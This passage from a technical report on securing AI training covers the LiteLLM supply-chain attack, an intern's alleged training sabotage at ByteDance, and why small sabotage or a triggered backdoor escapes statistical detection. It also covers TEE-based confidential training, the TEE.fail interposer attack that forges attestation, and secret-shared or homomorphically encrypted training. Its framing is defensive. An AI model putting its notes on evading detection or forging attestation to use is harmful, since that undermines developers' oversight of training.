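Mercor, which supplies training data to major AI developers, said it was one of thousands of organisations affected by the LiteLLM attack, according to teiss' *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The Record reported that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor would not tell reporters whether anyone had taken customer or contractor data. As in the Fireworks breaches, a developer could be exposed through a supplier even if it had never installed LiteLLM itself.

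Pinning dependencies would have protected many users. A project that does this lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, and the installer rejects anything else. A job pinned to an older LiteLLM would not have installed the malicious release. Waiting even a day before accepting new versions would also have worked here, though it delays urgent security fixes. Pinning also applies to build tools. The Trivy attackers tampered with release tags, which are names that someone can later point at different code. Pinning to a commit identifier prevents this because the identifier is a hash of the code. Gupta writes in *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*, a personal blog post, that LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it, which let the attackers steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

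Anyone with those credentials can upload a package that doesn't match the project's public source code. Reproducible builds make such a mismatch visible, because two parties can independently build the package from the same source and compare the hashes of the results. For the hashes to match, both must use the same compiler and libraries, and the build must not insert details such as the current time. This takes considerable work for large machine learning libraries, which contain code compiled for many kinds of accelerator.

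Build provenance is less demanding. The build service signs a statement of which source code it used and how it produced the package, and the installer rejects packages without one. Google (2023) recommended SLSA, a specification for such statements, alongside model signing because a signature alone leaves many questions about a model unanswered. If the attackers uploaded the malicious version of LiteLLM directly, as Gupta reports, a provenance check would have caught it. The check would not have caught a malicious version produced by the project's own build service, because the statement would have been accurate. Preventing that requires reviewing the source code and protecting the build service.

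A saboteur can also hide code in a model file saved in Python's pickle format. The safetensors format avoids this because a file contains only a description of each array (its name, type, size and position) followed by the raw numbers, so loading it doesn't run any hidden code. Developers still have to check the file's signature, because the format doesn't show whether somebody has altered the weights. They should also not run any Python scripts that come with the model until somebody has reviewed them.

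### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had sabotaged model training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for malicious interference. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million in the headline. According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, however, ByteDance rejected rumours that the incident involved thousands of GPUs and caused millions of dollars in losses.

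ByteDance sued a former intern, surnamed Tian, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). It also demanded 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The company alleges that Tian tampered with code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources, TechNode (2024) reported. It dismissed Tian in August. ByteDance says the interference affected a research project in its commercialisation technology team but no official projects or other business.

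*ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, by Wang and Jin, reports that a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case in November 2024. No ruling appears to have been publicly reported, so the motive, method and amount of damage remain one side's allegations. ByteDance has not published a technical account. If the company's dates are right, the interference began in June and continued into July, while colleagues on the project were presumably watching the results.

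Several ordinary controls apply to an insider of this kind.

| Control | How it would work | How an insider might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed changes | The scheduler runs only code that a second person has approved and signed | A harmful change can look like an ordinary bug |
| Separated duties | An intern can change their own experiments but not a colleague's code, data or checkpoints | Shared folders and libraries may give more access than the role suggests |
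| Protected logs | A separate system records every change, and the people it records cannot edit it | Nobody may read the log until a run looks suspicious |
| A clean rerun | Engineers repeat the run from a trusted checkpoint with reviewed code and compare the results | Small damage can look like normal variation |

Separating duties would probably help most, because an intern seldom needs to change other people's runs. Multi-party approval makes most sense for changes to libraries and checkpoints that many jobs share.

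### Why small sabotage is hard to see

Training the same model twice usually gives two slightly different models. The starting weights and the order of the data are often random. Even when both are fixed, the accelerators may add numbers in a different order, and rounding can then change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Such differences begin in the last digits and grow over many thousands of training steps. Faulty chips also introduce errors.

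Models trained with the same recipe can differ widely in how often they respond to a trigger. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, three such models ran the malicious command on an average of 10.5% of prompts containing the rare trigger, but one ran it on 20.0% and the other two averaged less than 6%.

Suppose a benchmark score varies between honest runs with a standard deviation σ, and sabotage lowers it by δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs roughly

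n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

honest runs and as many suspicious ones. If σ is 0.5 points and δ is 0.3, n is about 44. A laboratory can afford 88 runs of a small model but not of a frontier model, which it usually trains once. A saboteur who makes a competitor or colleague's model slightly worse may therefore never be noticed, since researchers are used to experiments that disappoint them. A backdoor that leaves the benchmark score unchanged is harder still to find, because no number of runs will reveal it in the score.

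Engineers can check for tampering without a statistical test if they make training deterministic by fixing the random seeds, the order of the data, the software versions, the number of accelerators and the order of every addition. Rerunning part of the training from the same checkpoint should then produce the same bits, so they only need to compare hashes of the two results. Any difference means somebody interfered or a machine made an error. Fixing the order of additions can slow training, and the rerun needs the same type of accelerator.

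A developer can check a training run for tampering by repeating only a random sample of the intervals between checkpoints. A 60-day run that saves a checkpoint every hour has 1,440 intervals. Repeating 72 of them takes about 5% more computing power and gives a 98% chance of catching a saboteur who interfered in 72 intervals, but only a 5% chance of catching one who interfered in a single interval. The developer has to choose the intervals after the job has submitted its checkpoint hashes, or a saboteur could avoid them. The rerun must also take place on machines that the suspect can't control. It will reproduce the effects of any data poisoned before signing, so it can only show that the approved code ran on the approved data. Hardware that proves which code a machine ran can provide some of the same assurance without a rerun.

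## Training inside hardware-protected environments

A developer that rents its whole cluster has no independent machines on which to rerun a job, and the cloud operator can read the job's decrypted data in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to solve both problems. It is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running, which the developer can check remotely before releasing any keys.

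*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of TEE made by Intel. SGX protects a single program, which keeps the trusted area small but makes complicated software hard to run. TDX protects a whole virtual machine, so ordinary Linux and the usual machine learning libraries work inside it. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. A training job's GPUs also need protection, which Nvidia introduced with its Hopper generation (including the H100) and extended with Blackwell (including the B200).

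### From start-up to the last checkpoint

Suppose a developer rents machines that each have Intel processors with TDX and eight B200 GPUs. The dataset is in cloud storage under envelope encryption, and the master key is in a key service that the cloud operator doesn't run. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, set out how the GPUs start. With the key service and storage added, the job could go like this:

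1. The operator switches the GPUs into confidential mode and resets them. Each GPU will run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine from an image that the developer prepared. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host never has, and records hashes of the software it loads.
3. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine carries out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange with the firmware on each GPU. This gives both sides the same session key without sending it over the link.
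4. The key service sends a random number. The processor and the GPUs sign reports that contain this number and the hashes of their software and firmware.
5. The key service checks the reports. If they pass, it unwraps the dataset's keys and sends them over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine downloads the shards and decrypts them in its protected memory. The driver then encrypts each batch with the session key and puts it in a bounce buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the batch and decrypts it in its own memory.
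7. The GPUs compute gradients and exchange them over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, which on Blackwell encrypts the traffic.
8. The virtual machine encrypts each checkpoint before writing it to storage.
9. When the job ends, the GPUs clear their state and the system destroys the session keys.

The bounce buffer is necessary because the GPU can't access the virtual machine's protected memory directly. The host can copy the buffer's contents but sees only ciphertext. It can't replay an old message, because the driver and the GPU each count messages and reject any that arrive out of order.

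Kubernetes clusters can start these virtual machines with Kata Containers, which developers also use for sandboxing. NVIDIA offers a reference design for this setup.

### What the key service has to check

The hashes in the processor's report come from a chain. Each time the virtual machine loads another component, such as the kernel or the training program, the processor can update a stored value:

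m_new = SHA-384(m_old ‖ hash of the component)

SHA-384 is a hash function similar to SHA-256, but with a longer output. If anyone changes a component or the loading order, the final hash changes. The key service checks that the hash is on the developer's list of approved values and that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate. Nvidia offers a service that runs these checks for both the processor and the GPUs, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Each GPU signs its report with a private key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacturing.

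The key service should also reject machines that run firmware with known flaws or are in a debugging mode. Nvidia's development mode, for instance, keeps encryption on but re-enables performance counters that could reveal information about the job.

The final value covers only what the processor recorded. If the approved image later downloads a Python package and runs it without adding it to the chain, the report does not change. The image therefore has to check every later download against a signed manifest.

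In a cluster of 1,000 such machines, the key service must check 1,000 processor reports and 8,000 GPU reports before training can begin. Hardware fails daily in the largest clusters, so replacements must be able to pass these checks without human approval. A firmware update changes the hashes, and if nobody adds the new ones to the approved list, the run can't restart after the next crash.

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up. That suits a short job better than a 60-day training run, during which somebody may discover a flaw in the firmware. The developer could require the job to produce a new attestation report before each checkpoint, and have the key service withhold the checkpoint's encryption key if the report no longer passes.

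Attestation can also help detect tampering. If the key service releases a signing key only to machines that pass attestation, a signature on a checkpoint is evidence that the approved image produced it. This method takes far less computing than repeating part of the run, but unlike a rerun on the developer's own machines, it depends on the hardware being sound.

### Who is kept out and who is not

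A TEE is mainly meant to keep out the people and software that run the host. It does much less to restrict anyone whose code runs inside it.

| Party | What the hardware prevents | What the party can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Host administrator or hypervisor | Reading or changing the job's memory and GPU traffic | Stop the job, delete its files, watch how much data moves and when |
| Someone using the server's remote-management chip | Reaching the job's data on the GPU | Cut the power |
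| Someone with a probe on the link between processor and GPU | Reading the data or changing it unnoticed | Interrupt the link |
| The job's code and its administrators | Nothing | Read the data and weights, and send them out if the network allows |
| Staff who approve images or manage keys | Nothing | Approve a malicious image or give themselves a key |
| The chipmaker | Nothing | Sign harmful firmware, or lose control of its signing keys |

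Chrapek and colleagues point out that a developer who uses TDX must trust the virtual machine's whole operating system and all its services. A malicious library like the one in the LiteLLM attack would therefore read the data just as easily inside a TEE. The attestation report would still be valid if the library was part of the approved image. A TEE wouldn't have stopped Linwei Ding either, because Google had given him access to the documents.

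A TEE can even make theft by insiders harder to notice. The operator's security tools can't inspect the inside of the virtual machine, and encrypted connections hide the contents of outgoing traffic. The developer has to run its own monitoring inside the virtual machine and still needs to limit outbound data.

### Two very different estimates of the cost

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied the simplest arrangement for training, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model. They tested six models, ranging from an image classifier to GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On four GPUs, hardware protection made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, a step took 16 times as long on average and 81.8 times as long for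 GPT-2 XL, which makes this approach impractical for training large models.

The cause was the way GPUs average their gradients. In a ring all-reduce, n GPUs form a circle and each splits its gradients into n pieces. The pieces go round the circle in n − 1 steps while the GPUs add them up, and the totals take another n − 1 steps to reach everyone. In each step, a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If the software starts k of these exchanges per training step, a GPU performs

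4 × k × (n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. For ResNet-50, the small image classifier, k was 5, which gives 60 operations on four GPUs. For GPT-2 XL, k was 142, which gives 1,704. The software normally starts many small exchanges so that they can take place while the GPU is still computing. Lee and colleagues found that with encryption this did more harm than good. They merged the gradients into larger pieces, which reduced the number of exchanges from about 145 to 9, but the job on four GPUs still took 3.03 times as long as without protection.

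A year later, Asad and Grunseid reported a much smaller overhead. They ran each job with and without protection on one machine with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and GPUs both times. One of their models was a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token.

| Model and number format | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Increase |
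|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, bf16 (16 bits per number) | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, FP8 (8 bits per number) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute all the extra time to encrypted communication between GPUs. Arithmetic ran at normal speed, and protection used only 700 MB of each GPU's 183 GB of usable memory. They say protection slowed FP8 training more than bf16 training because faster arithmetic makes communication a larger share of the step. This doesn't fit their figures very well, because the FP8 step was slower than the bf16 step even without protection. Their advice to use bf16 for protected training still follows from the measurements.

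The studies differ mainly in how they encrypted traffic between GPUs. Nvidia had not released drivers for protected training on several GPUs when Lee and colleagues did their work, so they wrote their own GPU encryption programs. They checked this substitute against a real H100 in confidential mode and came within 16% on the image models and an average of 1.3% on the language models. But they made the comparison on one GPU, so it could not test the encrypted exchange of gradients between GPUs, which produced nearly all of the slowdown.

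Asad and Grunseid used the NVLink encryption built into Blackwell. In a separate test on four B200s, it reduced the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB/s. (They call this a 10% loss, but it is 16%.) In the earlier study, communication without protection took at most 2.6% of a GPT-2 XL step. At the reduced speed, communication would take 19% longer, which would lengthen the whole step by at most about 0.5%. Delays on small messages would add to this, since encryption roughly quadrupled the time for a short write to another GPU, but these results don't suggest a slowdown by a factor of 41.

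The workloads differed too. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on one example per GPU at a time, so the GPUs did little computation between exchanges. When they split a GPT-2 model across two GPUs instead of copying it to both, protection added only 21% overhead.

For one Blackwell machine, the 10 to 13% range is the better guide. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low number, but they ran both versions on the same machine, which is a sound way to measure the difference. They did not test whether the protection keeps anyone out. Their result also doesn't apply to eight-GPU Hopper machines, where Nvidia's confidential mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. This avoids the overhead of encrypting the gradients, but anyone who taps the connection can read them.

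Hardware protection reduces performance less when running a finished model than when training one, because the GPUs usually exchange less data. Measurements from running models are therefore a poor guide to training. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4 to 8% loss on an H100, and NVIDIA measured losses of 1 to 7.5% in its own tests on eight-GPU B300 machines.

Protected training also takes more engineering time. Nvidia disables detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode because the measurements could leak information about the job. To find out why a step is slow, engineers may have to reproduce the problem on an unprotected machine with non-sensitive data.

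### Runs that need more than one machine

NVLink encryption on Blackwell covers at most eight GPUs. In larger jobs, gradients also have to cross the ordinary network. In an unprotected cluster, the network card reads them directly from GPU memory using RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks these direct transfers. The GPU has to encrypt its gradients and pass them through the bounce buffer to its virtual machine, which sends them to another virtual machine. That machine passes them through its own bounce buffer to its GPU, which decrypts them.

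On the tested system, the encrypted transfer path carried about 10 GB/s per GPU. The driver can use only about one processor core at a time to encrypt for each GPU, so adding threads didn't help. With 16 threads, the speed into the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s. In another test, it was 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across machines, but a rough estimate is possible. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient. Each machine first adds up its own gradients over NVLink, which leaves each of its eight GPUs responsible for an eighth of the total. The GPUs then exchange these parts with their counterparts in the other machines:

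all gradients = 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

share of each GPU = 140 GB / 8 = 17.5 GB

sent by each GPU = 2 × (M − 1) / M × 17.5 GB ≈ 35 GB

where M is the number of machines. At 10 GB/s this takes at least 3.5 seconds. A direct transfer through a 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 GB/s, would take 0.7 seconds. The real time could well be longer than 3.5 seconds. If sending and receiving have to share the same processor core, it doubles to 7, and at 3.5 GB/s it is 10 even if they don't.

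GPUs can exchange some gradients while calculating others, so whether a few seconds of exchange matter depends on how long the computing takes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a step on 4 million tokens needs 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Without protection, Asad and Grunseid's B200s each performed 627 trillion operations a second in bf16. At that speed, 64 GPUs need about 42 seconds to compute the step, which leaves ample time for a 3.5-second exchange to run alongside. With 1,024 GPUs, the computing takes only 2.6 seconds, but the exchange still takes 3.5. Even with perfect overlap, each step would then last at least 3.5 seconds, a third longer than the computing alone.

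The developer could process more tokens per step, which adds computation without adding gradients, although the model eventually learns less per token when batches are very large. It can also put different layers on different machines, which then exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. But large runs usually combine this with several copies of the model, and the copies still have to exchange gradients. Lee and colleagues' advice to merge small messages is still useful. On Asad and Grunseid's system, 64 KB transfers reached only 1.9 GB/s, compared with 9.6 GB/s for 64 MB transfers.

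### TDISP and rack-scale hardware

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard designed to remove the bounce buffer. It lets a virtual machine verify a device, such as a GPU, and then give it direct access to protected memory. Hardware at each end encrypts the link. The processor, the GPU and any switch that connects them must all support TDISP. For direct transfers over the network, the network card must support it too.

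Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP as an option for Blackwell with a compatible processor, firmware and driver. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary support was not yet shipping for the system they used, and they described TDISP as a direction, not a result they had measured. TDISP could remove the limit, but a developer planning a large run shouldn't rely on it without testing the exact hardware combination it intends to rent.

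Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform extends protection to a larger area. Nvidia says that confidential computing covers the whole of the platform's main system, the NVL72, which is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The earlier Grace CPU, used in Blackwell racks, had no confidential computing, according to Nvidia's comparison of the two CPUs. The platform was in production by June 2026, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

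A larger protected area helps even if traffic between racks stays slow. If 72 GPUs share the 140 GB of gradients, each is responsible for 1.9 GB and sends about 3.9 GB to other racks. At 10 GB/s, that takes 0.4 seconds instead of 3.5. The advantage disappears as models grow. With a trillion parameters, each GPU sends about 56 GB, which takes 5.6 seconds. The 10 GB/s figure is for Blackwell. Vera Rubin may do better because it connects CPUs and GPUs with a much faster link.

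Nvidia also offers network encryption for these racks at up to 800 gigabits per second (100 GB/s). That would be fast enough, but an operator who controls the network card can read any gradients that reach it unencrypted, so the card has to be inside the protected area too. Apparently no one has published measurements of protected training across several Vera Rubin racks, so it is too early to say that the problem is solved.

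### Attacks with a probe on the memory

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack on the TEEs in current Intel and AMD servers that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in October 2025. The attack uses an interposer, a small circuit between a memory module and its socket, to observe the data that the processor writes to memory. The processor encrypts this data deterministically, so the same content at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By recognising repeated patterns, the researchers recovered the secret key that an Intel machine used to sign its attestation reports. Chipmakers had accepted deterministic encryption to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

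Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which a dishonest cloud operator already has. Reported attack times range from three minutes, in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

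The researchers could use the stolen key to sign a report describing any software. One forged report contained meaningless hashes and still passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running a GPU job with no protection, by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer.

For a confidential training job, this defeats the check that decides whether to release the dataset's keys, on which all the other protections depend. The key service would accept the report as valid and send the keys to a machine whose operator can read them. The attacker doesn't have to probe a machine in the data centre where the job runs, because a key taken from a similar processor bought elsewhere could sign a false report for any machine. The operator, or an intruder who controls the scheduler, could then direct the job to that machine.

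A developer can prevent this trick by keeping a list of processors that it knows to be in secure buildings and releasing keys only to those. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users have begun to adopt such lists, along with checks on where a machine is located. Lists don't help if the attacker can open one of the listed machines. Chuang and colleagues also report that Intel cannot repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware is in use.

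Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also excludes them and plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Schneier on Security objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

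Intel and AMD are right that their documentation excluded these attacks. Chuang and colleagues accept that server TEEs are designed for data centres whose operators provide the physical security. But a customer who rents a TEE to avoid trusting the operator gets less protection than it probably expects, because the operator has the easiest physical access. Nvidia's position is harder to defend. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on memory as a goal and exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks". A probe that a hobbyist can build for under $1,000 does not seem sophisticated.

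A TEE is still worth using against an administrator without physical access to the server, or an intruder who has taken over the host remotely. Both are much more common than someone opening a server. But the attack supports Habryka's argument that a cloud company with unlimited access to the hardware could defeat its own protections, although the researchers tested Intel's and AMD's designs, not Amazon's Nitro.

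In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues conclude that current accelerators cannot withstand the most capable states. A Blackwell GPU relies on the host processor's TEE to isolate its memory and verify its code, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection can also get at the GPU. The draft requires accelerators that enforce their own isolation whatever the host does. It also requires tamper protection for the computing cores and memory, where the data is readable during training, and suggests that a chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion.

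Thiergart and colleagues also worry about composition attacks. A host that can't run its own code on an accelerator might still combine approved operations in an order that moves secret data to where the host can read it. The firmware could prevent this by accepting only an approved sequence of operations. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this and doesn't require the developer to trust the processor. Another possible defence is to merge many operations into larger programs and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. That wouldn't require the chipmaker's help, but it would make training software more complicated.

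Thiergart and colleagues urge laboratories to approach chipmakers while the designs can still change. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but they don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available by then. Until they are, a developer that fears a physical attack has to control the building as well as the software.

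## Training on data that stays encrypted or secret-shared

The memory-probe attacks work because a TEE decrypts the data inside a machine that somebody else may own. Two kinds of cryptography let other people's machines do the training without decrypting the data. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows arithmetic on encrypted data, so one server can train a model for a customer who keeps the key.

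Neither method requires trusting a chipmaker, although MPC assumes that the parties don't collude. Both slow training by a factor of thousands or more, whereas hardware protection added 10 to 13% overhead on one Blackwell machine.

### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose a data owner wants two companies to train a model on its data without either company seeing it. The owner splits every number x into two shares, a random x₀ and x₁ = x − x₀, and sends one to each company. The arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so either share alone is a random number, but the two add up to x. To handle fractions, the owner first multiplies each number by a fixed factor such as 2¹⁶ and rounds the result.

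The companies can add two secret numbers without communicating, because each adds the shares it holds. They can also multiply a secret number by a public one. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains that any linear function with public coefficients, including a matrix product with public weights, therefore needs no communication.

Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, because (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁) contains the terms x₀y₁ and x₁y₀, and neither company holds both factors. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of random numbers a and b and their product c. The companies receive shares of all three beforehand. They then compute and reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, and use

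xy = c + db + ea + de

If x = 6, y = 5, a = 2, b = 7 and c = 14, then d = 4 and e = −2, and the formula gives 14 + 28 − 4 − 8 = 30. The table shows one way to split these numbers into shares, which are kept small for readability.

| | x | y | a | b | c | Sends for d | Sends for e | Share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company 0 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Company 1 | −4 | 2 | −7 | 6 | −6 | 3 | −4 | 32 |
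| Total | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 4 | −2 | 30 |

Each company puts its own shares of a, b and c into the formula, and only company 0 adds the last term, de. Both companies now know that x − a is 4, but they learn nothing about x because a is random. They must never use a triple twice, because if the same a masked x and later x′, they could subtract the two values of d to get x − x′.

Each company sends two 8-byte numbers per multiplication. Multiplying two secret 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, X and Y, takes a billion multiplications, so each company would send 16 GB. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) works with whole matrices instead. The companies use random matrices A and B and their product AB, and reveal only X − A and Y − B. Each company then sends two million numbers, or 16 MB.

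Many experiments assume that a dealer who colludes with neither company makes the triples. Without a dealer, the companies can make them together using more cryptography, but this can take longer than the training itself.

### Why the non-linear steps cost more

A company can't tell from its share whether the secret number is positive. To find out, the companies have to convert their shares into shares of the number's individual bits and work through a logic circuit. According to *SecP-Tuning* (2025), comparing two 64-bit numbers takes seven rounds of messages and 3,456 bits. A multiplication takes one round and 256 bits, counting both directions.

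Language models use softmax to turn attention scores into weights that add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ − max) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − max)

Finding the maximum of 512 scores takes nine stages of comparisons, or 63 rounds of communication. With the default settings of *CrypTen* (2021), a software framework for MPC, the exponential takes eight squarings, and the division takes ten repetitions of a formula with two multiplications. Together, these steps take at least 91 rounds, one after another. If each message takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, the companies spend at least 1.8 seconds per model layer waiting for messages.

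Normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a model at a steady size, requires computing one divided by a square root. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard MPC approximation of this function is accurate only for inputs between about 0.1 and 100, while fine-tuning produces values well outside that range. When a model is only being run, a bad approximation spoils one answer, but in training the error enters the optimizer state and distorts every later update. *VeilTune* therefore scales each input by a power of two until it lies between ½ and 1, and undoes the scaling afterwards.

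Rounding can also ruin a training step. A product has twice as many fractional bits as its factors, so each company cuts the extra bits from its own share. The companies don't need to exchange messages to do this, but the result is occasionally wrong by about 2³². The probability for a product of size x is roughly |x| / 2³¹, which matters when a step contains many millions of products. Such errors affected about 10% of steps on texts averaging 17 tokens and half of the steps on texts averaging 100 tokens.

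Xie and colleagues detect a bad step by its huge gradients and multiply the update by a secret 0, which cancels it. Because the 0 is secret, neither company finds out which steps were skipped. Without this correction, accuracy on one task fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to guessing.

### Parties that cheat

Most of these systems assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A party that breaks the protocol can change the result. If company 1 in the example sends 4 instead of 3 for its part of d, and both companies continue with d = 5, their result shares add up to 35. Company 1 has changed x from 6 to 7 without knowing either number, and company 0 cannot detect this.

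Protocols that protect against cheating usually attach a secret-shared check value to each number, and the parties verify it before accepting a result. *MOZAIK* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with a small, already trained network, this protection raised the time for one input from 0.082 to 0.153 seconds. Most of the increase came from preparing more random material beforehand. The slowdown was larger in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026), where averaging model updates took 1,149 seconds with a semi-honest protocol and 6,234 seconds with SPDZ2k, which withstands cheating even by a majority of the parties.

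These checks don't stop the two companies in a two-party system from pooling their shares and reading everything. An intruder who breaks into both can do the same, so the companies should have separate owners, staff and cloud accounts. The checks also don't show whether the data was poisoned before the owner split it into shares. Secret sharing makes poisoned data harder to find, because neither company can read the documents alone.

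### Computing on ciphertexts with CKKS

Most recent work on encrypted training uses CKKS, an HE scheme for approximate numbers, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. In simplified form, a ciphertext is a pair (A, B) with

B = A × S + Δ × M + E

M contains the data, S is the secret key, A is random, E is a small random error called noise, and Δ is a scale factor. All of these except Δ are polynomials with thousands of coefficients. The owner of S subtracts A × S and divides by Δ, which leaves M plus a tiny error. Anyone without S would have to solve ring learning with errors, the mathematical problem the scheme's security depends on, to recover M.

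CKKS packs many numbers into one ciphertext, and one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses settings that fit 32,768 numbers in a ciphertext. To add up numbers within the same ciphertext, the server first has to rotate them into matching positions, which is slow. Much of the research is therefore about arranging the data so that it needs fewer rotations.

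Multiplication makes the noise grow. If Δ is 1,000 and we ignore the masking, the scheme might store 2.5 as 2,503 and 4 as 3,998, which are off by 3 and 2. Their product divided by 1,000 is about 10,007, which represents 10.007 instead of 10. Dividing by Δ also uses up part of the range of numbers the ciphertext can hold. The server can therefore carry out only a limited number of multiplications in a row, called levels, and Zhang and colleagues have 12 of them.

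When the levels run out, the server can restore most of them by bootstrapping. The owner supplies an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption formula on the ciphertext while everything stays encrypted. This produces a new ciphertext of nearly the same numbers with more levels available. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* that bootstrapping takes more than 100 times as much computation as a multiplication. In Zhang and colleagues' system, 919 bootstraps take up 407 of the 651 seconds in one training step.

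Because the server can only add and multiply, it has to replace every other function with a polynomial. Rho and colleagues approximate the exponential as

exp(x) ≈ (1 + x / 2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ)

which takes k squarings. For x = −1 the correct value is 0.3679. Three squarings give 0.3436 and ten give 0.3677, but ten squarings use up most of the 12 levels. Softmax also needs a maximum and a division, so Rho and colleagues changed the model to avoid it. Their replacement, a Gaussian kernel, computes each attention weight from the distance between two vectors and needs only the exponential. In their test it took 1.44 seconds, compared with 8.99 for softmax.

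Zhang and colleagues go further and evaluate some non-linear functions as part of the bootstrap, which reduced the time for one layer from 17.4 to 4.0 seconds.

### Measured training since 2017

Published running times for encrypted language models are often for inference, or running a model that is already trained. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports encrypted inference on a model with 8 billion parameters. Training is much harder because it adds the backward pass and the optimizer, and errors accumulate over many steps.

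In 2017 Mohassel and Zhang built the first MPC system for training neural networks. Two servers on a local network trained a three-layer network on 60,000 examples in 21,000 seconds. Only 653 seconds went to work that depended on the data, and the servers spent the rest generating multiplication triples. CrypTen later made MPC easier to use by providing an interface similar to those of ordinary machine learning libraries, though its published benchmarks cover inference. In 2022 *Piranha* moved three existing training protocols onto GPUs, one each for two, three and four parties.

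Recent work on language models mostly uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a public model's weights W and trains two small matrices, A and B, so that a layer multiplies its input by W + AB. For a 768 × 768 matrix W and a rank of 2, A and B together contain 3,072 numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. LoRA is more useful for training on encrypted or secret-shared data than for ordinary fine-tuning, because W stays public and multiplying by public weights is fast in both MPC and HE.

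Rho and colleagues used LoRA and the Gaussian kernel to cut the time to train a two-layer model on one 128-token text from 424 to 61 seconds. One pass through a dataset of 8,551 sentences still took 16.5 hours on eight GPUs. The average score across six tasks was 0.66, compared with 0.71 for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues made the same method about eight times as fast on the same hardware.

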